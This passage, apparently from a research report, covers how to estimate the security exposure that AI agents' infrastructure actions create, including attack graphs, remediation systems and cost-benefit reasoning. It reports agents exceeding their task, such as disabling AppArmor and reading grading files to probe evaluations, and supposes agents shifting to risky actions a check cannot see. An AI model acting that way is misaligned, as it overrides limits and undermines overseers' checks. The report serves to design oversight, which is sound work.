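Severity scores haven't done much better. *Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks* (Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson, 2012) used an international exercise with over 100 participants to test 18 ways of combining a system's CVSS scores into one figure. It compared each figure with the time attackers needed in 34 successful attacks and found that CVSS data alone didn't accurately represent that time. Measures that used all of a system's flaws did better than those that used only the worst one. This supports counting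 additional flaws, as the formula in the Ukrainian power-grid study does, but it doesn't validate the probabilities that formula produces. Because the test included only successful attacks, it also can't show whether the scores identify systems that would have resisted attack.

Data on attacks outside exercises supports the same conclusion. Holm and Rodhe's *A Model for Predicting the Likelihood of Successful Exploitation* summarizes a study by Allodi and Massacci that compared ways of choosing which flaws to patch. Choosing by CVSS score reduced risk by about 4%, no better than choosing at random. Choosing flaws with a published demonstration of an attack reduced it by up to 45%, and choosing flaws that appear in criminals' ready-made attack kits reduced it by up to 80%. Whether attackers already have tools to exploit a flaw therefore seems to be a better guide to risk than the flaw's severity.

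Holm and Rodhe's own experiment came closer to measuring the probability that a single attack step succeeds. They scanned 1,179 machines on a test network and matched the reported flaws with attack programs from Metasploit, a widely used collection. They restored the machine to its original state before each attempt. Of 5,839 attempts, 185 (3.2%) worked.

If the MySQL attack in the example network had a success probability of 0.032 instead of 0.6, the agent's firewall rule would raise the database's compromise probability by 0.02 instead of 0.35. But 0.032 is an average, and success rates varied widely between attack programs. One program worked in 40 of 53 attempts, while most of the 194 never worked. It attacked the Windows flaw that the scanner had missed in Sommestad and Sandström's test. Some attempts probably failed because the scanner had reported a flaw that wasn't there. Holm and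 Rodhe also left most of the programs' settings at their defaults, which a skilled attacker would adjust.

They then trained a model to predict which attacks would work, and it identified 68% of those that did. This is more informative than its overall accuracy of 98.2%, because always predicting failure would have been right at least 96% of the time. The two most useful inputs were the length of the attack program and the number of system versions it supported. An agent's action changes neither, although it may determine whether an attacker can run the program.

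### Measured exploitability on one machine

*HAVE* (Sammartino and Pasquini, 2026) replaces assumed probabilities for attack steps with estimates based partly on tests of a copy of the machine in question. Its program runs a harmless version of a known attack many times, restoring the copy before each attempt. It then combines the observed success rate with a probability based on the CVSS score, giving the observed rate more weight when the tests leave less uncertainty.

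In the tests, the severity scores were wrong in both directions. Protections that move a program to unpredictable places in memory can stop an attack that relies on knowing those locations. An attack that overflows a program's memory failed in all 100 attempts against a fully protected program, although its severity score implied a 0.85 probability of success. Command injection, the kind of flaw Snowflake had, lets an attacker's text run as a command. These protections do nothing against it, and the attack worked every time it was tested.

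Sammartino and Pasquini put the results into an attack graph with two routes from the internet to an industrial control system:

| Attack step | Probability from CVSS | After testing |
|---|---|---|
| Internet → web server | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| Web server → internal server | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Internet → second server | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Second server → internal server | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Internal server → control system | 0.45 | 0.94 |

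The route through the web server almost disappears, but the one through the second server becomes nearly certain. Overall, the attacker's chance of reaching the control system rises from 0.40 to 0.89.

The size of that correction depends partly on the starting values. The last step and the step from the internet to the second server both use command injection, but the last step starts at 0.45 because Sammartino and Pasquini had partly adjusted its score for local conditions. If it had started at 0.72 like the other step, the overall chance would have risen from 0.64 to 0.92. Sammartino and Pasquini also designed the graph themselves, so it doesn't show how wrong CVSS-based estimates usually are.

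Their sensitivity test is more persuasive. They tried four versions of the formula that turns CVSS scores into probabilities, and the estimates ranged from 0.14 to 0.65 without testing but only from 0.83 to 0.94 with it.

In another test, a small causal experiment, they ran a published attack on sudo, a program that lets users run commands with administrator rights. The attack succeeded in all 50 attempts with the memory protections off and failed in all 100 with Ubuntu Linux's default protections on. Differences between companies can't explain this, because the researchers changed the protections themselves. If an agent turned those protections off to make an old program work, these results would be direct evidence that it had made an attack step easier.

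The tests measure only whether an attack succeeds once the attacker is in a position to use the flaw, not how often attackers would try or get that far. Sammartino and Pasquini treat their success rates as lower bounds, because a better attack program might succeed where theirs failed. To measure an effect on incidents, researchers would need something like a randomized trial, and the 2024 review found none among its 18 studies. They could set up many identical decoy servers, open a port on a random half of them and count the break-ins. This would measure the causal effect of the port, but only for attackers who are interested in decoys.

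### Attack rates that go out of date

Incident data reflects how attackers behaved when researchers collected it. The 2024 review left out studies from before 2017 because changes such as the rise of ransomware might have made them irrelevant. Its sources date from 2023 or earlier, and the Israeli survey asked about attacks in 2019 and 2020. The review points out that patching and reducing attack surface have been around for decades, so they probably still help, but the figures could still be out of date.

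If every kind of attack became three times as common, exposure measures would still rank systems in the same order, but the yearly probabilities they give would be too low. When attackers get faster, the risk rises most for short exposures. Suppose attackers take 100 days on average to find an open port and are equally likely to find it on any day. If an agent leaves the port open for three days, the chance that they find it is 3%. If the average falls to five days, the chance rises to 45%. For a port that stays open all year, the same change raises the chance only from 97% to almost 100%.

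Two cases from 2026 show that discovery can be at least that fast. Wiz's automated tool found Snowflake's flaw five days after the merge, and the attacker in the GitHub campaign planted most of the hidden commands within 43 minutes. These cases don't establish an average discovery time, because nobody counted the openings that attackers missed. But they are a good reason not to assume a three-day opening is too short for anyone to notice.

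New tools can also change which actions matter most. Suppose AI assistance raises the chance of a successful attack on the web server in the example network from 0.2 to 0.6. The database's compromise probability then rises from 0.12 to 0.36 without the agent's firewall rule, and from 0.47 to 0.53 with it. The rule now adds only 0.17 instead of 0.35, because more attackers can compromise the database without it. An engineer who updated the attack rate but kept the old step probabilities would therefore overestimate how much the rule raises each attack's chance of success.

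## Running these estimates inside an AI agent

An AI agent could run these tools before changing a system, then go ahead, choose a narrower change or ask a person. Researchers have already built systems that estimate in advance the risk that an agent's action will make a service slow down or fail. That risk can be low even when the action gives attackers a major opportunity.

### One access change, step by step

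Suppose staff in the example network need to query the database from their desks for three days, and an agent plans to let the workstations connect to it. A check before the action could have six steps:

1. Record the present state. The agent saves the firewall rules, the list of machines, the latest scan results and the step probabilities, with the date of each.
2. Write the intended change as a plan. This one opens port 3306 to the workstations and closes it after three days.
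3. Apply the plan to a model or copy. In an attack graph, the agent adds one fact, that the workstations may connect to the database.
4. Run the same tools on the original and the changed version.
5. Compare the results with each baseline. The rule raises the database's compromise probability from 0.12 to 0.47. If a web-server patch will install tonight, the do-nothing baseline from tomorrow is zero, and the rule raises it to 0.43. If only one analyst needs access, the agent should also compare its plan with opening the port to that analyst alone.
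6. Record what the tools couldn't model, such as unknown flaws, machines missing from the list, and copies of the data that staff might make.

The agent must then apply exactly the plan it assessed. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) tested models that edit configuration files. A leading model was right 97.6% of the time, but 6 of 83 tasks came out correct on some runs and corrupted on others. An agent that assesses one version of a file and then writes the file again might therefore apply a version it never assessed. In the paper's remedy, the model names only the resource, the setting and the new value, and an ordinary program edits the file.

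Producing a plan on a copy can also be difficult. Alsaid and colleagues tried to compare Terraform plans before and after repairs without contacting a live cloud, and succeeded for only 14 of 68 real-world modules. Many modules depended on components that wouldn't load in the test environment. Adding scaffolding to get around this raised the number to 45. An agent working in a company's own environment would probably do better.

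For the last step, a survey of network-operations agents, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), suggests counting missing knowledge as part of the risk:

risk = α × blast radius + β × novelty + γ × (1 − coverage)

Coverage is how well the tests exercise whatever the change touches, so low coverage raises the estimated risk. The weights α, β and γ are judgment calls, and the total doesn't show which part is missing. The agent should therefore also give the reviewer the list of gaps.

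### Which tools answer in time

An agent can usually wait seconds or minutes for an answer, but not hours.

| Tool | Result for the access change | When the result is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against opening the database port to everyone | Pass | At once, from the plan |
| Attack graph | No newly reachable machine, but two more paths to the database | Under a second, with stored scan results |
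| Probabilities on the graph | +0.35 | At once, if someone has already chosen the step probabilities |
| Expected loss | +$2,900 over three days | At once, if someone has already estimated the attack rate and the loss |
| Google's attack exposure score | Not available beforehand | Up to about six hours after the action |

The attack graph is the most useful of these for a quick decision, because it shows the new paths and doesn't require guesses about attackers. The permission comparison doesn't apply here, since a firewall rule isn't an access policy, but it would suit an agent about to give someone's role more permissions.

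The agent can answer quickly only if the machines have already been scanned. Ou and colleagues measured a scan time of 236 seconds per machine, so scanning 200 machines one after another would take about 13 hours. The agent therefore has to use stored scans, and its answer can be no more current than they are. If its task installs new software, the agent should at least rescan the machine it changed on the copy, which would add about four minutes.

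### GuardedAct

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, describe GuardedAct, which repairs online applications made of many small services that depend on one another. A language model proposes repairs of five types: restarting a service, draining it, shifting traffic, limiting requests, or rolling back a configuration. GuardedAct tries each proposal on a simplified copy of the application that replays five minutes of recent measurements. It then calculates a blast radius:

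blast radius = sum over downstream services of (traffic weight × chance of degradation)

The sum covers services within three dependency links of the one being repaired. A service counts as degraded while its error rate is more than five percentage points above normal or its 99th-percentile response time is more than 50% above normal. The "chance" is the share of a simulated minute that the service spends degraded. If a restart degrades a service of weight 0.8 for half the minute and one of weight 0.3 for a fifth of it, the blast radius is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.46.

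GuardedAct then combines this with r, a score for how easily someone can undo that type of action:

rollback confidence = 1 − (blast radius ÷ largest blast radius among the candidates) × (1 − r)

By default, it carries out actions that score at least 0.6 and sends the rest to a person. A candidate with a very large blast radius can raise the other candidates' scores above this threshold. For example, a restart has an r of 0.1. If it has the largest blast radius of the candidates, it scores 0.1 and goes to a person. If another candidate has a blast radius ten times as large, the restart scores 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91 and goes ahead.

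Cai and colleagues caused five kinds of fault in a test social network, 100 times each, and compared four methods:

| Method | Trials that recovered | Healthy services degraded by the repair | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 0% |
| Fixed list of repairs | 66.0% | 19.8% | 0% |
| Model limited to the five action types | 78.0% | 14.2% | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 35.0% |

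The copy added about eight seconds per action, which is short enough for most repairs. However, more than half of the reduction in damage (11.4 of 20.4 points) came from limiting the model to five action types, before any use of the copy. People reviewed 35% of GuardedAct's actions and none of the others', so their reviews may account for some of the remaining improvement.

### Separate limits for separate risks

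*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates three risks separately: how widely an action's effects would spread, how likely it is that nobody could undo it, and how uncertain the prediction is. The system measures uncertainty by how much five prediction models disagree. Each risk has its own limit, and the system rejects an action that exceeds any of them.

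In one test, a network fault hit a payment service. The standard repair, a restart, scored 0.52 for spread, 0.59 for irreversibility and 0.38 for uncertainty. The system rejected it because its irreversibility score was above the limit of 0.55. The system drained the service's connections instead, which resolved the incident in 52 seconds.

Dai and colleagues tested the system on a 41-service ticket-booking application with 11 kinds of fault. With the system, 11.2% of repairs failed or made things worse, compared with 18.3% for a fixed list of repairs. It resolved 78.6% of incidents, compared with 76.1% for the fixed list. A language model with no risk check did worst, with 21.4% of repairs failing or making things worse and 72.4% of incidents resolved. The system's 11.2% was still slightly above the 10% ceiling the researchers had set.

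This system also passed 36.5% of decisions to people, while the fixed list had no human help. In a fairer comparison, the researchers adjusted several methods to ask for help about 34% of the time. Their system then had a bad-repair rate of 11.4%, compared with 13.8% for the best alternative. They left out their single-score version, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the separate limits.

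### Low disruption and high exposure

Neither system measures what an attacker could do. Dai and colleagues trained their estimate of spread on whether services became slow, faulty or overloaded within 60 seconds of an action. Opening the database to the workstations would not slow anything down, and an attacker might not arrive for months.

GuardedAct has no action type for opening a network path. If it had one, the agent's firewall rule would degrade no services, so its blast radius would be zero. As long as some other candidate action disrupted something, the rule would get a rollback confidence of 1, the best possible score. Disconnecting a server that an attacker controls would reduce exposure, but it could get a poor score because other services depend on that server.

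One of the five existing action types, configuration rollback, can already raise exposure, because it might restore an old firewall rule that let too many machines in. Configuration rollback has an r of 0.9, so its rollback confidence can never fall below 0.9, however many services it disrupts. At the default threshold, GuardedAct would always carry it out without asking anyone.

The uncertainty limit in Dai and colleagues' system might stop an unusual access change, because models trained on past repairs would probably differ in their predictions of whether it would fix the fault. Those predictions don't cover security exposure, so a familiar change that opened a path for attackers could still pass.

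### The closest systems for attacker exposure

*COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the measurement an agent would need. Its agents propose changes to defend a network against a known attack and apply them to an emulated copy that runs real firewall and router software. The system then repeats the attack and compares the share of attack steps that succeed with the share in the original network. If a change raised that share from 0.6 to 0.8, it would increase exposure by 0.2 on this measure.

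In the tests, 46.7% of the proposed changes hindered the attack and kept basic connections working, compared with 10.7% when a single agent proposed them. So the method can distinguish useful defenses from useless ones. But it needs an existing emulation of the network, and it repeats a fixed script. A script written before the agent's firewall rule existed would not include an attempt to go from a workstation to the database, so the measured change would be zero. To detect the change, someone would have to add an attack that uses the new path or use an attacker that looks for new paths.

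*i-EXAM* (Podder, Ganim and colleagues, 2026) extends the SPEAR attack-graph planner. It builds a network model from scans, applies a change the administrator selects, and recalculates the easiest attack. Like SPEAR, it suggests only changes that strengthen the network. To assess the agent's rule, the administrator would also have to set a workstation as the attack's starting point, because the rule doesn't shorten the easiest attack from the internet.

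Other recent systems address related problems. In *Aether* (2026), agents turn the purpose of a network change into tests on a digital copy of the network. Such tests could confirm that the firewall admits only the workstations, but could not show what an intruder on one of them could do next. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assesses changes that people make to an agent, such as giving it a new model. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) includes a tool that flags increases in an agent's authority, such as wider credentials.

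No published system appears to estimate, before an agent takes an ordinary task action, how much that action would add to attackers' opportunities. Seven searches of the preprint server arXiv, each covering papers from either June 2025 or January 2026 onward, found none. The searches didn't cover news, other websites or commercial products, so a security company may already sell one.

### Agents' own judgment

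Without such a system, the agent has to judge the risk itself. Ji, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) with 69 kinds of routine operations task, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. They worded each task in 32 ways, varying how clearly the instruction stated the action, how precisely it named the target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one.

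The five combinations of agent and model acted on the wrong target or went further than necessary in 27.0–46.3% of all runs, and in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted at all. The share of their actions that were correct and stayed within bounds fell from 67.9% when the instruction named the target exactly to 8.6% when the target was vaguest.

The potential damage made almost no difference to whether the agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones. This suggests these agents wouldn't become more cautious just because an action could affect more people. However, most of the models were small, the researchers had turned off requests for confirmation, and only the wording indicated how much was at stake. Newer models may be more careful.

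Asking an agent to review its own work helps, but not enough to replace a separate check. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked agents using more capable models to review code after the agents had introduced a flaw into it. The agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases.

Models can also raise too many false alarms. In *CISAF* (2025), a language model checked attack graphs of research computing systems. A human evaluator disagreed with the model on 124 of the 226 attack techniques it marked as "exposed", but on only 5 of the 222 it marked as "protected". An agent like this would rarely miss a danger, but would interrupt people so often that they might stop reading its warnings.

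### Action logs and resulting states

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined both the commands agents ran and the systems they left behind. It tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 infrastructure tasks, with three attempts at each task. The systems passed 91.5% of the checks on whether they worked afterward and 80.9% of the checks on whether the repair would last, for example through a restart. They passed only 38.9% of the cleanup checks, but these all came from two tasks, so the rate may not be typical.

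A review of 16,511 logged commands flagged 27 as risky. Two of them turned off AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts what programs can do, across a seven-machine storage system because an AppArmor profile was interfering. The system could still pass every functional check afterward while giving an intruder more freedom. A before-and-after comparison would detect this only if it included AppArmor's settings. The logs cover only 515 of the 648 attempts, and an unflagged command isn't necessarily safe.

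Poor cleanup can turn a short exposure window into a long one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent forgets to remove its firewall rule and the rule stays for a year. With the earlier invented inputs, the expected loss is 0.9 × $2,900 + 0.1 × $350,000, or about $37,600, which is thirteen times the loss from the planned three days. A rule that expires automatically would avoid most of that loss.

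### An incomplete inventory

A comparison can't include machines or permissions that the agent never found. In *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!*, Goldberg, Engelberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in a company's live AWS environment. They work for Sola Security, which sells one of the three systems in the test. Sola's product keeps a prepared map of the environment, while Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had to explore it with read-only access.

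The researchers pooled the findings from all three systems' answers to 28 questions, weighted them by importance, and scored each system by its share of the weighted total. On the four blast-radius questions, Sola's product scored 0.60, Claude Code 0.28 and Codex 0.29. There was no independent answer key, so a danger that all three systems missed doesn't lower any system's score. The two coding agents took an average of 172 and 152 seconds per question, which is quick enough for many decisions.

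One answer shows how an incomplete search can mislead. Asked which roles could read the company's storage buckets, Claude Code reported that no bucket policies existed. A note below the answer disclosed that it had sampled 40 of roughly 5,000 buckets. In fact, 65 buckets had policies granting read access to anyone, although other settings may have blocked some of that access. Even a random sample of 40 would miss all 65 about 59% of the time:

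(1 − 65/5,000)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.59

The agent would have needed a random sample of about 230 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

A company can reveal this kind of error by requiring the agent to report, with every answer, how many items it examined and how many exist. It can also compare two independently made inventories. Suppose a network scan finds 90 machines, the cloud provider's bill lists 80, and 72 are on both. The scan found 90% of the machines on the bill, so it probably found about 90% of all machines, which implies a total of about 100. The two lists together contain 98, so about two machines are on neither. This estimate is too low if both lists tend to miss the same machines, such as temporary servers.

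### Actions missing from the plan

A Terraform plan leaves out anything an agent does outside Terraform, such as copying a password to a wiki page. Dai and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their system, whose fixed list of actions can't express choices such as which earlier version of a program to restore.

A second snapshot after the action can reveal what the plan left out:

unplanned change = actual state after the action − state the plan predicted

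In the example, the plan predicts one new firewall rule. If the snapshot also contains a new database account that all the staff share, either the agent did something the tools never assessed or someone else created the account. An engineer should check the log before blaming the agent.

The snapshot misses changes to systems it doesn't cover, as with Glow's screenshots. An engineer can look for those changes by checking the log for commands that match nothing in the plan, especially ones that send data out. A company can also prevent many unplanned changes by letting the agent submit plans to a separate program but not change the system directly. But an agent that can read confidential files and reach the internet could still publish those files.

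### Actions the measure cannot see

An agent may come to favor actions whose risks a measure misses, even if it isn't trying to hide anything. Suppose a company blocks any plan that raises the database's compromise probability by more than 0.1. The agent proposes a firewall rule that would raise it by 0.35, so the company's check blocks the plan. The agent then exports the customer records to a shared folder that every workstation can already read. Staff get their data, and the attack graph shows no new path to the database, but an intruder on any workstation can now read the records without attacking the database.

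Training could make this a habit if it rewarded agents for finishing tasks with little measured exposure. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimizing a limited evaluation signal must neglect qualities the signal omits. A study by Chen and others, cited by Agyekum and Santos, provides some evidence of a similar effect in code. In that study, using an automated security checker as a gate increased latent security degradation from 12.5% to 20.8%.

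A change in the mix of actions would be a warning sign. Suppose a company's agents open 40 network paths and export 10 sets of records in the month before the company introduces the check, then open 10 paths and export 40 sets in the month after. New paths have fallen by three-quarters, but the agents have still shared data 50 times, now mostly through exports.

Having human testers check a random sample of approved actions would provide stronger evidence. If the measured exposure keeps falling while the testers find as many openings as before, the agents have probably shifted to actions the measure misses. The agents must not be able to see or influence these tests. In InfraBench, 22 of the 27 flagged commands probed the evaluation, and one combination of agent and model ran the grading script and read the files that recorded its reward. The company should run the tests from an account the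 agents can't use, and it shouldn't let them mute a scanner's findings.

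## Whether an exposure estimate can be weighed against the benefit of a task

Suppose the three days of database access would let staff in the example network prepare a sales report that the company would otherwise pay a freelancer $600 to produce. With the invented inputs used earlier, opening the database to the workstations adds $115 to $11,500 of expected loss. Both amounts are in dollars, so it seems the agent could subtract the added loss from the $600 and go ahead if the result is positive.

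That would be the right way to decide if five premises hold:

1. Someone can put the task's benefit in money.
2. Someone can estimate the added expected loss closely enough to show whether it is larger or smaller than the benefit.
3. It is acceptable to trade the interests of the people who gain against those of the people who lose.
4. The option with the higher expected value is the right one.
5. The agent can judge each action on its own.

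Each premise is reasonable in some cases and fails in others.

### What a task is worth

Researchers who test AI agents now put a price on tasks, as companies do when they pay a wage or an invoice. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) multiplied the hours a professional would need by the median wage for the occupation. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used the costs that freelancers reported for their past projects. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used prices given by office workers in China, or experts' estimates where there was no price. Anthropic had its model Claude estimate how long a person would have needed for the work in 100,000 real conversations, and multiplied that time by wages.

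| Source | Average price | Average hours of human work | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | $633 | 28.9 | $22 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | $391 | 8.6 | $45 |
| Anthropic | $55 | 1.4 | $39 |
| Zhou and colleagues | $6.86 | 2.3 | $3 |

A freelance project can realistically cost $600, although the median in Mazeika and colleagues' data is $200. Patwardhan and colleagues' hourly price is about fifteen times Zhou and colleagues', partly because Zhou and colleagues chose work for junior staff and partly because wages differ between countries. At the higher price, Zhou and colleagues' average task would cost about $105 instead of $6.86. An agent that compares prices with expected losses might therefore accept an exposure in one country that it would refuse in another, even if the same data were at risk. *AlphaEval* (2026) shows some of this uncertainty by giving each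 task a range of values based on the 25th and 75th percentiles of wages.

A price is also an imperfect measure of benefit. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that do professional work, warns against equating pay or working hours with economic return. The sales report has no benefit if nobody reads it, but its benefit could be far more than $600 if the company needs it to close a large sale tomorrow and no freelancer is available.

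Checking and correcting the work reduces the benefit too. In Patwardhan and colleagues' cost analysis, the average task would cost $361 if a professional did it. OpenAI's GPT-5 could attempt it for less than a dollar, but reviewing the result cost $86, and in 61% of cases the professional's own work was better. If the professional redoes the task in those cases, the average cost is:

$1 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 ≈ $307

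The model therefore saves $54, not $361. Today's models are much better than GPT-5 and would save more. However, *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) points out that a cheaper run can raise the total cost if it leads to more rework.

An agent creates the exposure whether or not its work is usable. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) assigns a task's dollar value to an AI's output if it matches or beats an expert's. By that standard, an agent with a 60% chance of preparing an acceptable sales report worth $600 has an expected benefit of $360. The chance can be much lower for complicated projects. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent completed 15.8% of the Remote Labor Index's projects to a professional standard. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives that result as 16.1% and dates it to July 2026, up from 2.5% in October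 2025.

The published prices also come mostly from tasks that need no new access. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that require personal information or a company's own software. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes the tasks in GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third benchmark as relatively self-contained. A task that requires an agent to open a database is different, so the agent's owner is a better source for its value than any benchmark.

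An agent could estimate a task's value itself, but its estimate might be biased. Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's time estimates for 1,000 software tasks with the recorded times. The rank correlation was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates (1 would be a perfect ranking). Claude tended to overestimate how long short tasks take, and an agent that judged value from such estimates would accept too much exposure for trivial work.

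The stakes may also be rising. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* compares users' tasks with freelance job postings and finds that the typical task's value rose by about 25% over seven months. Still, the owner can usually price ordinary office work to within a factor of a few, while the potential loss from added exposure is much less certain.

### Whether the loss is larger than the benefit

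The agent only needs to know whether the loss is more or less than the benefit, not its exact size. If the sales report were worth $20,000, the agent could go ahead, because even the highest estimate of the loss is $11,500. If it were worth $50, the agent could refuse, because even the lowest estimate is $115. At $600, the estimate doesn't settle the question, because the company could gain $485 on average or lose $10,900, depending on how often attackers come.

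What the company can calculate is the attack rate at which the two sides are equal:

attack rate × 0.35 × $2,000,000 × 3/365 = $600

The expected loss is larger than the benefit if serious attacks happen more than about 0.10 times a year, or once every ten years.

With this break-even figure, the owner only has to judge whether the attack rate is above or below 0.10 a year, which is easier than estimating the rate itself. An owner who can't give a precise estimate may still be confident that the rate is above 0.10, for example because the company fought off two serious attacks last year. If every plausible rate is above 0.10, more research to narrow the range would be a waste of money because it wouldn't change the decision.

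It is also useful for comparing plans. Each row of this table changes one feature of the original plan and keeps the benefit at $600.

| Plan | Break-even attack rate |
|---|---|
| Open the database to all the workstations for three days | One every 10 years |
| Close it after one day | One every 3 years |
| Forget to close it for a year | One every 1,200 years |
| Three days, with a loss of $14 million instead of $2 million | One every 67 years |
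| Three days, but open it to only one of 20 workstations | 1.7 a year |

With one workstation, the plan is worthwhile at nearly every attack rate the company considered plausible. Redesigning the action can therefore do more than studying attackers to settle whether the plan is worthwhile.

The break-even figure doesn't show how often attacks actually happen. The earlier incident data implied between 0.2 and 0.8 attacks a year. The original plan would be a bad one at that rate, but the data covers whole organizations and all kinds of incident. The break-even figure also depends on the other inputs, as the $14 million row shows.

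A company that is uncertain about the attack rate can still calculate an expected loss by averaging over the possible rates, but the result depends on the range it assumes. If it is 90% sure that the rate is between 0.02 and 2, the log-normal curve used earlier gives an average loss of about $3,100, so the agent should refuse. A colleague who put both ends of the range ten times lower would get an average loss of about $310 and tell the agent to go ahead. Without data to choose between the two ranges, averaging can't settle whether the agent should do the task.

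### The Gordon–Loeb model

The best-known economic model of this kind of trade-off concerns the opposite decision, how much a firm should pay to become less exposed. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, let v be the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security. L is the probability of an attack multiplied by the loss if it succeeds, and S(z, v) is the chance of success after the firm spends z dollars. The expected net benefit of the spending is:

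[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

Suppose the agent's rule stays in place, so the chance that an attack succeeds, v, is 0.47. With an attack probability of 0.5 and a loss of $2 million, L is $1 million and the expected loss is $470,000 a year. Suppose spending z dollars on security lowers the chance of success to S(z, v) = v ÷ (1 + z/100,000), so that spending $100,000 would halve it. The best amount to spend is about $117,000, which lowers the chance of success to 0.22 and the expected loss by $253,000. Spending the full $470,000 would lower the chance of success to 0.08, but the firm would be worse off than if it spent nothing.

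Gordon and Loeb prove that for two broad families of S, the best amount to spend on security is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. This limit doesn't apply to the benefit a company should give up to avoid exposure. The result assumes that security improves smoothly and that each extra dollar buys less of it, whereas refusing a firewall rule removes most of the exposure in a single step. With the agent's rule in place, the database's expected loss over three days is about $3,900, and 37% of that is $1,400. A task worth $2,000 is above that limit, yet refusing it would avoid $2,900 of expected loss and leave the company $900 better off. Later researchers relaxed one of the model's conditions and found cases where a firm should spend up to the whole expected loss.

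In one of the two families, protecting very vulnerable information costs too much to be worthwhile. With one set of figures in the paper, the firm should spend nothing if v is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. A series of careless actions could push a database past the upper limit, and the model would then imply that the firm should leave it unprotected. That conclusion would be wrong if the firm could cheaply reverse the actions.

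### Losses that fall on other people

The loss in Gordon and Loeb's model is the firm's own. If the database holds only the firm's sales plans, and the firm would bear the whole cost of a breach, others have little reason to object if it risks those plans for $600.

The trade is harder to justify when the database holds customers' records and the benefit is the company's convenience. Suppose there are 50,000 customers, and a breach would cost each of them an average of $100 that the company never repays, for a total of $5 million. At an attack rate of 0.05 a year, the comparison depends on whose losses count:

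| Losses included | Added expected loss over three days | Compared with $600 |
|---|---|---|
| The company's $2 million | $290 | Go ahead |
| The company's $2 million and the customers' $5 million | $1,000 | Refuse |

If the company did compensate its customers, the amount would belong in only one of the two totals.

Economists call harm to people outside a decision an externality. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* cites earlier economic work for the point that private companies' security decisions often harm a much broader group of victims. In models of firms whose risks are linked, each firm spends too little on security when attacks are untargeted and can spread between firms, because some of the benefit goes to other firms. Firms may spend too much when attackers choose their targets, because some of that spending diverts attackers to somebody else.

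Including the customers' losses corrects the arithmetic, but the customers still take a risk for the company's benefit. The best defense of the trade is that each customer's risk is tiny, about 1.4 cents in this example, and that customers accept similar risks in exchange for the company's services. Any company that keeps customer records exposes its customers to some danger, and *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* notes that a firm can't remove all of its attack surface without doing less business. Cost-benefit analysis also often adds gains and losses across different people on the grounds that the winners could compensate the losers.

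Those arguments work better for an average customer than for every customer. A leaked address might cost most people nothing, but it could endanger someone hiding from a violent former partner, and no later payment would make up for that. The company may also have promised to let only certain staff see the records, and a $600 benefit doesn't release it from that promise, even if the total is positive. So before the company compares totals for customer data, it needs a reason to think its customers have accepted this kind of risk.

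### Losses that end the firm

Expected value is a sensible rule for a company that takes many small risks, because good and bad luck tend to average out. Gordon and Loeb assume that firms are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average result, and consider this reasonable for most security decisions. But they exclude catastrophic losses, for which they expect a firm to be risk-averse.

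Whether a loss is catastrophic depends on how much the company is worth. At an attack rate of 0.05, the agent's rule adds about a 1 in 7,000 chance of losing $2 million. The expected loss is $290, so expected value favors doing the task, which is worth $600. A company worth $100 million would survive the $2 million loss, but one worth $2.1 million would have only $100,000 left and would probably close.

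One common way to model risk aversion treats every halving of a company's wealth as equally bad. These are the largest chances of losing $2 million that each company should accept for $600:

| Rule | Company worth $100 million | Company worth $2.1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 3,300 |
| Every halving of wealth is equally bad | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 10,700 |

The two rules almost agree for the large company. The small company should refuse the task under the second rule, because 1 in 7,000 is too high. But the second rule assumes one of many possible degrees of risk aversion, and the owner can't tell from the attack graph or the loss data which degree to adopt.

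Investors who own shares in a hundred companies might reasonably prefer each company to decide by expected value, since one failure would hardly affect their total holdings. Employees can't spread their risk across companies like this. Bankruptcy also limits what a company can lose. If a breach did $50 million of damage, a company worth $2.1 million would lose at most $2.1 million, so a calculation based on its own losses would leave out nearly $48 million that falls on others.

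### A thousand actions that each pass

Judging actions separately saves a great deal of work, and it is often harmless when the agent weighs expected values. If the agent measures each action's change in expected loss from the system's current state, the changes add up exactly to the total change. So if each of a thousand actions has a benefit greater than its added loss, their total benefit will also exceed their total added loss.

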